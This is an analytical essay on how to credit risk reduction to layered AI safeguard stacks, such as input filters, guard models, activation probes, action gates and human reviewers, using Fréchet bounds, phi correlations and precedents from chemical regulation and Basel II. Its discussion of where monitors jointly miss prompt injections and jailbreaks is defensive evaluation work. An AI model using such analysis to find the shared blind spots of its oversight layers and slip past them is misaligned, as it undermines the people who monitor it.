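# Whether worst-case dependence is a defensible default for crediting AI safeguard stacks

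## Stacked safeguards, joint failure and the worst-case bound

A safeguard stack is a set of protective measures around an AI system, arranged so that a harmful request, answer or action gets through only if every measure misses it. Developers of large language models build such stacks, an approach engineers call defence in depth, because no single measure is reliable enough by itself. A developer, auditor or regulator assessing the stack then faces the hard question of how much risk reduction to credit to it as a whole. Tests usually measure how often each safeguard fails, but much less often measure how frequently all of them fail on the same case. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observed that the security literature routinely recommends layering without measuring whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs.

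When an assessor knows how often each safeguard fails but not how often they fail together, one option is to assume worst-case dependence, meaning that the failures overlap as much as the individual rates allow. The stack then earns no more credit than its best single safeguard. The more common approach is to assume that the safeguards fail independently and multiply their failure rates. On the same test results, the two estimates of the stack's failure rate can differ by a factor of hundreds.

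### Layers and miss rates

Each measure in a stack is called a safeguard, or a layer. A stack for a chatbot might contain a filter on incoming prompts, a guard model (a second language model trained to classify prompts or answers as harmful), a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, and an adjustment to how the main model picks its words. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven such safeguards. Software agents, which send emails, edit files or move money, need checks on their actions as well as their text. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied gates that examine each action an agent proposes before it runs. The gates were one layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Other stacks add access controls on documents, or a human reviewer.

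The basic measure of a single layer is its miss rate, the fraction of harmful cases in a stated population that the layer fails to stop. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) expresses this as the probability that a judge raises no flag given that an action violates the policy, under a specified distribution of actions. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless actions that are flagged.

A miss rate means little unless the population it was measured on is stated. Using the same rules throughout, Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of 560 harmful actions overall. It missed 6.1% of the 344 from a collection whose earlier failures had prompted patches to the rules. It missed 52.9% of 87 from an outside collection, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials and software supply chains. What counts as a "stop" also needs to be defined in advance. One of Yang's judges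 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human instead of allowing or blocking them, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss.

The joint miss rate is the fraction of harmful cases that every layer in the stack misses. Safety depends on this rate, which cannot be calculated from the layers' separate miss rates alone.

### Why the separate rates leave the joint rate open

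In a hypothetical stack of three safeguards, each layer is tested on the same 10,000 harmful cases. The input filter misses 1,000 of them (a miss rate of 0.10), the output classifier misses 500 (0.05) and the human reviewer misses 200 (0.02).

Under independence, a miss by one layer does not change the other layers' miss rates. The classifier therefore misses 5% of the 1,000 cases that got past the filter, or 50 cases, and the reviewer misses 2% of those 50, or one case. The joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

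Now suppose that the 200 cases the reviewer missed share some feature that also defeats the filter and the classifier. All 200 get through, and the joint miss rate is 0.02. That is 200 times the rate independence predicts, even though each layer's own miss rate is unchanged. If the filter or the classifier instead caught each of those 200 cases, none would get through, and the stack would do better than independence predicts.

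Testing each safeguard separately does not measure the conditional miss rates. The joint miss rate always equals the filter's miss rate, times the classifier's miss rate *among the cases the filter missed*, times the reviewer's miss rate *among the cases both of the others missed*. Assuming independence means using the overall rates, 0.05 and 0.02, for the second and third factors. If the reviewer's 200 misses all lie inside the classifier's 500, and those all lie inside the filter's 1,000, these factors are instead 0.5 and 0.4, and the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.

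The conditional rates can be high for ordinary reasons. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the example that if the input classifier cannot parse Telugu text transliterated into another script, the output classifier probably cannot either. They also point out that a judge model tends to be fooled by the same input as another model from the same provider.

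Assumptions about how safeguard failures are related can change which of two designs looks safer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layering by comparing a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to a set of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If ten of the weaker techniques fail independently, and harm requires all ten to fail, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If their failures overlap completely, it is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique.

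Yang's results show that pairs of safeguards with similar individual miss rates can have very different joint miss rates. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the actual rate was 1.3%, or seven actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplying gives 1.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2%, or 29 actions. An assessor who had only the separate rates would have had no reason to expect the second pair to miss about four times as many actions as the first. The actions were written for the test, and no attacker was adapting to the safeguards, so these rates should not be applied to a hostile setting.

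Lowering a layer's own miss rate may not help the stack either. When Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules to the rule layer, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But it still caught the same number of harmful actions that a panel of three judges had let through.

### The Fréchet bounds

Although the separate miss rates do not fix the joint rate, they do confine it to a range. For layers with miss rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ on the same population of cases,

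max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

These are the Fréchet bounds. According to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), George Boole knew the inequality for joint events in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that the bounds cannot be tightened without information about the dependence.

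Any case that all the layers miss is also a case that the first layer misses. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered controls on generative AI, uses the same observation. The joint miss rate therefore cannot exceed p₁. The same reasoning applies to p₂ and every other layer's miss rate, so the upper bound is the smallest of them.

The lower bound follows from the largest fraction of cases that the layers can catch together. Layer i catches a fraction 1 − pᵢ of the cases. The fraction that at least one layer catches is at most the sum of these fractions, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ), and equals it only when no two layers catch the same case. The joint miss rate is therefore at least 1 − n + (p₁ + … + pₙ), the expression above, or zero if that expression is negative.

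For the three-layer stack, the upper bound is 0.02. The lower bound is 0, because the miss rates sum to 0.17 and 0.17 − 2 is negative. This is typical, since the lower bound for three layers rises above zero only if the average miss rate exceeds two thirds, and few people would deploy such a stack. By contrast, two layers with miss rates of 0.8 and 0.7 must jointly miss at least half of all cases, however their failures are distributed.

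An example with 100 harmful cases shows how a stack reaches the upper bound. The filter must miss ten of them, the classifier five and the reviewer two, but the assessor can choose which cases each one misses.

| Filter misses | Classifier misses | Reviewer misses | All three miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1–5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.02 |
| 1–10 | 1, 2, 50, 51, 52 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.02 |
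| 1–10 | 1–5 | 5, 6 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1–10 | 1–5 | 99, 100 | none | 0 |

The stack reaches the bound in the first two rows, where the filter and the classifier also miss both cases that the reviewer misses. The weaker layers do not have to agree on the other cases. In the second row, the filter catches three of the cases that the classifier misses, and the stack still reaches the bound. The worst case requires only that every other layer also miss the cases missed by the strongest layer, the one with the lowest miss rate.

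The same arrangement is possible for any number of layers and any miss rates. Each case gets a difficulty score drawn evenly from 0 to 1, with low scores for the hardest cases, and each layer misses exactly the cases that score below its own miss rate. Every layer then has the right miss rate, and all of them miss a case exactly when its score is below the smallest rate. This arrangement is comonotonic, meaning that a single underlying variable drives every outcome in the same direction. Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard set out the general theory for financial risks in *Model Risk Management*. For safeguards, it means that there is one scale of difficulty, and a case hard enough to get past the best layer gets past all the others.

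Some possible arrangement reaches the upper bound, so no argument that uses only the separate miss rates can lower it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which studies the mirror-image problem of AI components that must all succeed, shows that actual joint distributions attain both Fréchet limits, so improving on either requires further information. That information must concern the overlap itself, and knowing only that the dependence is positive is not enough. Ferson and colleagues explain that, for two events, positive dependence raises the lower end of the range to the product of the rates but leaves the upper end unchanged. For three or more layers, the corresponding condition is stronger than a positive correlation between every pair, as Li (2026) shows in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. If the three-layer stack meets that condition,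 its joint miss rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.02, and assuming independence gives the most optimistic figure in that range.

The worst-case bound is a limit, not a prediction. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for evaluating deployed AI systems that includes the Fréchet range among its tools. In the paper's example, two controls fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so the probability that both fail is somewhere in [0, 0.1]. Srivastava describes this result as a statement about an interval rather than an estimate. Anyone who adopts the upper end as the stack's credited miss rate is choosing an assumption for the safety argument from the values the evidence permits.

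### Phi and its ceiling

For two layers, one extra number is enough to fix the joint miss rate. Score each case 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it, so that each layer produces a column of ones and zeros. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. The average of a column is the layer's miss rate p, and its variance is p(1 − p). Multiply the columns together, and the average of the result is the joint miss rate, since the product is 1 only where both layers miss. Putting these into the definition of correlation and rearranging gives

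joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity to describe what a deployer gains from a second layer. It is exact for two layers that examine the same inputs. When phi is zero, it reduces to the product, and the second term measures how far the pair departs from independence.

That second term is large relative to the product of the miss rates when those rates are small. For the classifier and the reviewer, with miss rates of 0.05 and 0.02, the product is 0.001 and the square root is about 0.0305, roughly thirty times larger. A phi of 0.1 therefore raises the joint miss rate from 0.001 to about 0.004, and a phi of 0.3 raises it to about 0.010, ten times the rate under independence. Correlations that a social scientist would call weak can thus remove most of the benefit calculated by multiplying the miss rates.

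Phi can equal 1 only if the two columns are identical, meaning that the layers miss exactly the same cases, which is impossible when their miss rates differ. If the classifier misses five cases in a hundred and the reviewer misses two, the columns must differ on at least three. Setting phi = 1 in the identity then gives a joint miss rate of about 0.0315, which is impossible because it exceeds the reviewer's own miss rate of 0.02. The formula can also return a negative probability if the correlation is set too low. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a supposed correlation of −1, for which the formula yields −0.123. The correlation between those events can only range from −0.327 to 0.763.

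To find the highest phi a pair can have, set the joint miss rate equal to the smaller of the two miss rates and solve. Writing p₁ for the smaller rate,

highest possible phi = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ).

This equals 1 only when p₁ = p₂. It is 0.69 for the filter and the classifier, 0.62 for the classifier and the reviewer, and 0.43 for the filter and the reviewer, whose miss rates differ most.

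A reported correlation should be read against its ceiling. A phi of 0.43 is the worst case for the filter and the reviewer, because the filter then misses every case the reviewer misses. Yang's two judges with equal miss rates also have a phi of about 0.43, by the identity above, but their ceiling is 1, and each judge catches about half of the cases the other misses. Yang therefore reports phi both as a raw value and as a fraction of its ceiling.

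The way a test is built can push the measured correlation between two stages' failures close to 1, even without an attacker or a shared weakness in the models. Li found this in a two-stage system for detecting network intrusions, where the second stage's correct answers were just the first stage's correct answers renamed, in all 20,958 audited samples. When the second stage was given a separate task, the correlation fell to between 0 and 0.78.

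With more than two layers, pairwise correlations do not determine the probability that all layers fail together. Li constructs two situations in which three events each have probability 0.5 and every pair occurs together with probability 0.27, so the pairwise correlations are the same. All three events coincide with probability 0.04 in one situation and 0.27 in the other. For the three-layer stack, suppose that tests show every pair of layers to be exactly independent, with joint miss rates of 0.005 for filter and classifier, 0.002 for filter and reviewer, and 0.001 for classifier and reviewer. Li's formula for three events then allows a joint miss rate for the whole stack anywhere from 0 to 0.001. The pairwise tests have lowered the upper limit from 0.02 to 0.001, but that is still ten times the product of the three layers' individual miss rates, 0.0001.

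### What the worst-case bound does not assume

Under worst-case dependence, the joint miss rate equals the smallest miss rate among the layers, so the assessor doesn't need to calculate a correlation. For a pair of layers, this puts phi at the highest value their miss rates allow, which may be 0.9 or 0.4. Phi can reach 1 only when the miss rates are equal, so worst-case dependence is not the same as "assuming a correlation of 1". An analyst who sets phi to 1 in the identity when the miss rates are unequal will report a joint miss rate above the true maximum.

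The worst-case bound allows for any overlap between the layers' misses, but it takes each miss rate as given. Those rates come from finite tests. Srivastava notes that even 299 trials without a single failure support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.01, and that a claim of 0.001 takes 2,995 clean trials. A cautious assessor may therefore want to raise the miss rates before combining them. If the assessor doubles all three, to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04, their product is 0.0008. That is eight times the earlier product but still 25 times smaller than the worst-case bound on the original rates, so a safety margin on each layer is no substitute for an allowance for dependence. The margin is also needed with the worst-case bound, because if the reviewer's true miss rate may be as high as 0.04, a bound of 0.02 is too low and the assessor has to use 0.04.

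Layers may fail on the same cases, and the *estimates* of their miss rates may also be wrong in the same direction, for example because the testers measured all of them on one set of unusually easy prompts. Pedroni and Zio (2013), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Fault Tree Models with Dependent Basic Events*, call the first objective dependence and the second state-of-knowledge dependence. They examined both in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to the failures of its parts, with six basic events. Both changed the probability of system failure substantially, but objective dependence, where present, was likely to have a much larger effect. This is one small example from conventional engineering, but it is a reason to establish how much the layers' failures overlap before refining the second decimal place of a miss rate.

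In the three-layer example, the worst-case bound still credits the stack with stopping 98 of every 100 harmful cases, the same as the reviewer achieves alone. Total collapse, a joint miss rate of 1, would require every layer to miss everything, which contradicts the miss rates used in the calculation. Events that defeat the whole stack, such as an outage that disables every layer at once (an extreme common-cause failure) or an attacker who has learned to beat them all, raise the miss rates themselves. Worst-case dependence can therefore be too optimistic, because the bound does not cover such events if the tests behind the 0.02 never included them.

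The most harmful dependence also differs between quantities. For example, the chance that at least one layer wrongly refuses a harmless request is highest when the layers' false alarms never coincide.

### One population of cases

Everything above depends on all the miss rates referring to the same cases, a condition that is easy to break in practice. The proof of the upper bound counts every joint miss as one of the strongest layer's own misses. That step fails if the strongest layer's rate comes from a different set of cases.

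Suppose the reviewer's miss rate of 0.02 was measured on plainly worded harmful requests, while the filter's 0.10 and the classifier's 0.05 were measured on disguised ones. Nobody has tested the reviewer on disguised requests, so for those the evidence supports a bound of 0.05, and quoting 0.02 would claim too much safety. Such an error can be large, since Yang's rule layer had a miss rate of 6.1% on one collection and 52.9% on another.

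A mismatch can also make the bound needlessly loose. In many deployments, the human reviewer sees only what the automatic layers have let through. If the reviewer misses 2% of those cases, then 0.02 is a conditional miss rate, which testing the layers separately does not normally provide, and multiplying by it is valid however the layers' failures depend on each other. If the filter and classifier together miss at most 5% of all cases, the stack misses at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the reviewer's 2% had instead been measured on all cases, the worst-case bound would be 0.02.

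Tests of AI safeguards often break the condition in a less obvious way. A common method is to let an attack program search for a prompt that defeats one safeguard, start a new search against the next, and compare which harmful topics got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the two safeguards have then faced different prompts about the same topics. Making a prompt look fluent to a statistical filter may not help it get past a guard model. The comparison shows which topics can get past each safeguard, but the identity with phi, which describes two layers receiving the same prompt, does not apply. A related problem arises when one layer in a sequence rewrites the prompt, because the next layer then receives a different input from the one its developers may have tested it on.

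The choice of population also affects how severe the worst-case bound is. Darapaneni and colleagues model a document assistant with made-up but plausible detection rates. Against direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the system's own, the model misses 40%, the input classifier 30% and the output filter 50%, while document-level access control does nothing. Against attempts to retrieve documents without authorisation, the first three miss everything and access control misses 2%. If harmful cases are split equally between the two kinds of attack, access control has the lowest average miss rate, 0.51, which is therefore the worst-case bound for the pooled population. Calculated separately for each kind of attack, the bounds are 0.30 for injection and 0.02 for unauthorised retrieval, which average to 0.16. This figure is lower because it takes into account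 which layer is strongest against each attack. Both calculations assume worst-case dependence, so an assessor can claim the reduction without assuming independence.

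## What a default rule is and how to judge one

A default is the value or rule that an assessor uses until evidence justifies another. The worst-case bound for the three-layer stack of filter, classifier and reviewer is 0.02, but the assessor still has to decide how to use it.

### Three uses of the worst-case bound

An assessor might treat 0.02 as an *estimate*, the best guess at how often harm gets through. The assessor might instead treat it as a *limit on claims*, so that nobody may claim credit for a lower rate, even though the true rate may well be lower. Or the assessor might treat it as a *starting point* and lower it once the developer shows how far the failures actually overlap.

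An objection to one use of the bound may not apply to the others. The objection that safeguards rarely fail on perfectly nested sets of cases is a good reason to reject the bound as an estimate. Both of Yang's pairs, for instance, had joint miss rates well below it. These results do not count against the bound as a limit on claims, which should be above the true rate. The objection that no evidence could ever earn the stack more credit applies to a permanent limit but not to a starting point. However, a starting point becomes a permanent limit in practice if nobody has said what evidence would change it. Only an error in the miss rates themselves undermines all three uses.

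Some of the disagreement is about who should be responsible for caution. Many philosophers and statisticians think risk assessors must weigh the consequences of error when they choose a number. MacGillivray (2019) criticises this view in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* and defends value-neutral risk assessment. Under a value-neutral approach, the assessor would report the likely joint miss rate and leave any limit to the decision-maker.

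### The precautionary argument

The usual argument for starting at the worst-case bound is that nobody knows how far the layers' failures depend on each other, that wrongly approving a dangerous system is worse than wrongly delaying a safe one, and that the party seeking credit can best gather the missing evidence. The conclusion is that credit should stay at the worst case until that party supplies that evidence.

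The premise about ignorance is strongest when testers have tested each layer separately. Troffaes and Coolen, in *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, studied a system that fails only if both of its components fail. Without assuming independence or having tests of the whole system, they found that the range for its failure probability started at zero and that more component data did not shrink it to a point. Tests of the whole system do shrink the range. If the system fails n times in N tests, their range runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion. With s = 2, four failures in 1,000 tests give a range of 0.0040 to 0.0060.

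Assessors can therefore often learn more about dependence, and they seldom start out knowing nothing. They may know that two judge models come from the same provider, or that one layer reads text while another checks access permissions. Even an assessor who knew nothing about dependence could conclude only that the figure lies between 0 and 0.02. Choosing 0.02 requires a further reason, which the premise about costs is meant to provide.

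Adam Finkel defended that premise in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), which he wrote as a member of a US National Research Council committee on the risks of air pollutants. He described a traveller who does not know whether the airport queue will take 20 minutes or no time at all. She would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so she allows for the queue.

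One objection is that delay does harm too. According to an article from the Cato Institute, the US government complained in its 1990 *Regulatory Program* that risk assessments built on "reasonable worst-case" assumptions directed scarce resources towards trivial risks. Another objection is that knowing one error does more harm than the other justifies some margin but doesn't show how large it should be. The traveller's reason to leave early doesn't justify leaving the day before. Roger McClellan and Warner North, who sat on the same committee, replied to Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* (1994). They thought the traveller would want to hear the likelihood of each delay: about 30 minutes normally, a 20% chance of another 10 to 30, and less than a 5% chance of more than an hour in total. She could then choose her own margin.

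A developer is well placed to gather the evidence because it has the models, the logs and the test sets. Finkel argued that studies that might show a lower risk attracted far more money and attention than studies that might show a higher one. A regulator could use this imbalance by starting from a cautious assumption and letting interested parties test it.

The party best placed to gather evidence is also best placed to select favorable evidence. Troffaes and Coolen imagine an experimenter who tests one component only when the other has not failed, which makes the tested component look better. A developer could do something similar by reporting joint results only for attacks on which the layers fail differently. Placing the burden of proof on the developer works only if someone else has a say in which cases the tests include.

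Someone who accepts all three premises has a reason to choose a cautious value, but not yet the most cautious one. The worst-case bound is also simple to apply, because the assessor can calculate it from the miss rates without deciding how much caution is enough.

### Choosing by the worst expected result

Decision theorists have formal versions of this kind of caution. Under maximin, the decision-maker ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under gamma-maximin, the decision-maker considers every probability distribution consistent with the evidence, finds each option's lowest expected value, and picks the option for which that value is highest. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares gamma-maximin to a game against nature, in which nature chooses the distribution that does the most damage. If the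 evidence rules out no distribution, the two rules agree.

An assessor who bases a decision on the worst-case bound is applying Gamma-maximin to the dependence between layers. The measured miss rates determine which joint distributions are possible, and the assessor plans for the worst of them.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model protected by the three-layer stack. The assessor expects 1,000 harmful attempts before the next review, and each one that gets through does one unit of harm. Delaying the release until that review would lose five units of benefit. A Bayesian assessor, who puts probabilities on the possible joint miss rates, thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.02.

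| Choice | Expected loss at a joint miss rate of 0.001 | Expected loss at 0.02 | Worst expected loss | Bayesian expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 20 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Delay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gamma-maximin favours delay, because releasing could have an expected loss of 20. The Bayesian releases the model, because the expected loss of 2.9 is less than the loss of 5 from delay, and would switch to delay only if the probability of the worst case rose above about 21%. Plain maximin also favours delay, but on the cruder ground that all 1,000 attempts could conceivably get through. If the loss from delay were 25, Gamma-maximin would favour release, while plain maximin would still favour delay however good the test results were.

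Bayesians object that Gamma-maximin ignores how plausible the worst case is. The verdict in the example would be the same if the chance of complete overlap were one in a million. Unequal losses don't justify the rule either, because the Bayesian calculation already includes them. If each harmful case did two units of harm, releasing would have an expected loss of 5.8, and the Bayesian would delay as well. An assessor who raises the losses to reflect caution and also assumes the worst joint miss rate counts the same caution twice.

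Troffaes gives an example in which Gamma-maximin picks an option that is not the best under any probability the evidence allows. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Gamma-maximin picks the first bet, because the expected value of the second could be as low as 2.28. Yet at every probability in the range, either the second or the third bet has an expected value of at least 2.40. Troffaes considers the rule appropriate for someone who cares only about the most pessimistic solution and will disregard other reasonable ones.

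A defender of the worst case can ask where the Bayesian's 10% came from. The 1994 committee, in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, called the assessment of subjective probabilities difficult and "essentially untried in a regulatory context". If the developer supplies the figure, the developer largely decides the outcome. (There are more systematic ways to choose a prior over dependence.)

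The two approaches are also more similar than they look, because an average depends heavily on its worst case. In the example, the 10% chance of complete overlap contributes 2 of the 2.9 units. Finkel makes this point more generally about risks that are uncertain by a large factor. If the median estimate is X and its standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is about 14X, not far below the 90th percentile of 19X. So an assessor who wants only the expected value still has to work out the upper end first.

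### Defaults in chemical risk assessment

The most thorough debate about defaults concerns cancer-causing chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to estimate risks at doses far below those that produce measurable numbers of tumours in animals. Where the science does not settle which model is right, the agency uses a default. One default is to assume that, at low doses, cutting the dose by a factor of 1,000 cuts the risk by the same factor.

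The National Academies committee approved of having defaults. It feared that without them, the choice of model might depend on whether regulating a substance seemed politically feasible. It also noted that a default places the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to use something else. But its members could not agree on how to choose defaults or when to abandon them, and they published the two opposing papers as appendices.

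Finkel called his principle "plausible conservatism". Scientists would first decide which models were plausible, and the EPA would adopt the one that tended to give the highest risk estimates. The agency would depart from that model when persuasive evidence, reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists, showed that another was now the most cautious plausible model.

This principle alone does not justify worst-case dependence. Finkel wanted a generic default to be plausible as a general rule, and he set aside an even more cautious dose-response model because it seemed plausible only for certain chemicals. The math behind the worst-case bound shows that complete overlap is possible. To meet Finkel's standard, advocates of worst-case dependence would also have to show that complete or nearly complete overlap is plausible for safeguard stacks in general.

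McClellan and North objected to using caution as the test for replacing a default, though not to cautious defaults themselves. They thought this test would be too hard to meet, discourage research and keep risk estimates at their initial level. In their example, formaldehyde, the default method gave an upper estimate of 0.016 for the cancer risk at one part per million. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the tissue of rats lowered the estimate to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys then lowered it to 0.00033, almost a fiftyfold reduction overall. They also wanted to leave value judgments about safety to the officials who manage risks. In *Risk assessment*, McClellan (2003) again argued for replacing defaults with science specific to the substance.

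According to Resources' *Has risk assessment become too conservative*, every re-evaluation of the EPA's risk estimates proposed up to that time had lowered the estimated risk, generally by a factor of about ten. But a lower estimate isn't always better. The EPA cut its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by almost nine-tenths after researchers modelled how the body processes it. Portier and Kaplan then analysed the uncertainty in the model's inputs. According to the National Academies committee, their analysis suggested that an agency wishing to stay equally cautious should have raised the estimate instead. An assessor could easily make the same mistake with safeguards by replacing the worst-case bound with a measured overlap and forgetting the measurement's margin of error.

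*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by another National Research Council committee, proposed two thresholds for alternatives to the EPA's defaults. The EPA should replace a default only when an alternative was "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. It should report an alternative alongside the default when the two were comparably plausible, even if the alternative was less than 50% likely. The committee also wanted the agency to publish specific criteria for each kind of default, so that researchers would know what to demonstrate.

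A strict default can have frequent exceptions when there are written criteria for departing from it. A 1996 US law requires a tenfold safety factor to protect children from pesticides unless the EPA has sufficient evidence for a different value. The EPA wrote down which evidence it would weigh, such as effects before and after birth, and found the factor unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases, according to the National Academy of Sciences report.

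The same report warns about "missing defaults", which are assumptions that analysts make without stating them. One example is treating two variables as independent when nothing is known about how they are related. That may be reasonable, but it sets the correlation to exactly zero when it could be anywhere between −1 and 1. An assessor who multiplies miss rates for lack of a better method has therefore also adopted a default, and needs to justify it.

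There is also an organisational reason to make defaults hard to abandon. *Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, treats them as a way for senior officials to control the decisions they delegate. On this account, departing from a default should require strong evidence and some assurance that the alternative still serves the policy's purpose.

### The Basel II rule

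Bank regulators have used a displaceable default for dependence. Basel II, the international accord on bank capital published in 2004, allowed banks to model their own operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failure. A bank had to hold enough capital to cover a loss that it expected to exceed in only one year out of a thousand. Banks calculated separate figures for different kinds of operational risk, and the accord's default was to add them together.

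A bank could use its own correlation estimates instead if it satisfied its national supervisor that its estimation system was sound and applied with integrity, and that the bank validated its assumptions and allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, particularly in periods of stress. The accord thus put the burden of proof on the bank and made the supervisor the judge of the evidence, but it did not specify how much evidence was enough.

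Adding the figures assumes that all the risks have their one-in-a-thousand year together, which is cautious but not a true worst case. Suppose each of two risks has a 0.0008 chance per year of causing a loss of 100 million euros. Each risk alone falls below the one-in-a-thousand threshold and needs no capital, so the sum is zero. But if the losses never coincide, the chance of losing 100 million in a given year is 0.0016, and the bank needs capital for it. The corresponding assumption for safeguards, that their failures are nested, does give the highest possible joint miss rate, so Basel II is a precedent more for the procedure than for the mathematics.

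The accord also set a limit that applied regardless of the evidence. A bank could use insurance to reduce its operational-risk capital by at most 20%, however good the insurance was.

The Basel Committee abandoned the arrangement in its December 2017 reforms, which took effect internationally in January 2023. It replaced the banks' own models with a single formula based on a bank's income and past losses, which also removed the option of using correlation estimates. The committee had found the models too complex and their results too hard to compare between banks. Those complaints were about the modelling as a whole, so they don't show that adding the figures was a bad default. But a regulator who invites evidence has to be able to evaluate it, as the committee's difficulties with the models show.

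### Four tests for a default

Any default for stacked safeguards, including independence, can be judged by how often it understates risk. The worst-case bound never understates risk if the miss rates are accurate and refer to the same cases. Assuming independence gave an accurate estimate for one of Yang's pairs and a far too optimistic one for the other. A fuller judgment would require comparing the credit that many stacks received with the results of later joint tests.

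Judging a default also requires checking whether it changes decisions. In the release example, the assessor should release the model if its joint miss rate is below 0.005. Independence gives 0.0001 and the worst case gives 0.02, so the assessor would release the model under the first default but not the second. If the reviewer missed only 0.4% of cases, both defaults would lead to release and the choice between them would not matter. For any stack, the two defaults lead to different decisions only when the acceptable rate lies between the product of the safeguards' miss rates and the smallest single miss rate.

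A third consideration is the behaviour the default rewards. A developer who is allowed to multiply miss rates has little reason to test the layers together, because the test would probably reduce the credit. If the default is the worst case, a joint test can only increase the credit, unless it shows that the miss rates were wrong. But the developer may then see less point in adding a layer weaker than the best one.

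Finally, the assessor should say in advance *what evidence displaces the default*: which population of cases, how many, who selects them and what result is good enough. Suppose the developer in the example must show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.005. Running 598 harmful cases through the whole stack without a joint miss would be enough. But a stack with a true rate of 0.001, one-fifth of the limit, would fail that test about 45% of the time. A test of 2,000 cases that allows up to four joint misses is at least as strict, and the same stack would pass it about 95% of the time.

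## Independence as the default

Multiplying failure rates is a habit from hardware engineering, where it has often worked. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, traced its success to the assumption that hardware components share no design faults and wear out separately. A safeguard misses a case because of its design or training, not because of wear, and a second safeguard with the same blind spot will miss that case too. Multiplying miss rates is therefore sound only if the safeguards' blind spots are unrelated.

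### The case for multiplying

The main argument for assuming independence is that safeguards with different mechanisms should miss different cases. A text-matching rule misses a dangerous command whose wording is not on its list, while a judge model misses one whose effects it assesses incorrectly. Knowing that a command got past the list therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether the judge will assess it correctly.

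Some evidence for this comes from defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a probe of the protected model's internal activity with separate classifier models trained on the same kind of data. On a set of test attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. But a lower correlation isn't necessarily zero, and detectors whose scores are weakly correlated overall can still miss the same attacks.

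*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, relies more heavily on differences in mechanism. Its seven layers come from five fields, including cryptography, aviation safety and computational biology, and the paper argues that layers from different fields overlap little. Attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against a single layer. Multiplying the layers' estimated bypass rates gives a success rate of 0.045%, which the paper calls an idealised best case. Three of the layers depend on interpreting a conversation's meaning, so an attack that gets past one may get past the others. The paper therefore adds a correction that raises the estimate as the assumed correlation rises, but the assessor has to choose the correlation.

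Multiplication also has two practical advantages: it needs only the separate miss rates, and it gives credit for every layer that catches anything. Adding a fourth layer that misses half of all cases to the filter, classifier and reviewer would halve the predicted joint miss rate, from 0.0001 to 0.00005, while the worst-case bound would stay at 0.02.

However, the worst-case bound is just as easy to calculate, and multiplication can give credit for layers that add nothing. Adding an exact copy of the classifier would cut the predicted rate by a factor of twenty without stopping any more cases. Nobody would knowingly claim credit for a copy, but two judge models trained on similar data may be more alike than they appear.

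### Why hard cases cause joint misses

Eckhardt and Lee showed that two safeguards whose builders never communicate can still miss the same cases more often than independence predicts. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs.

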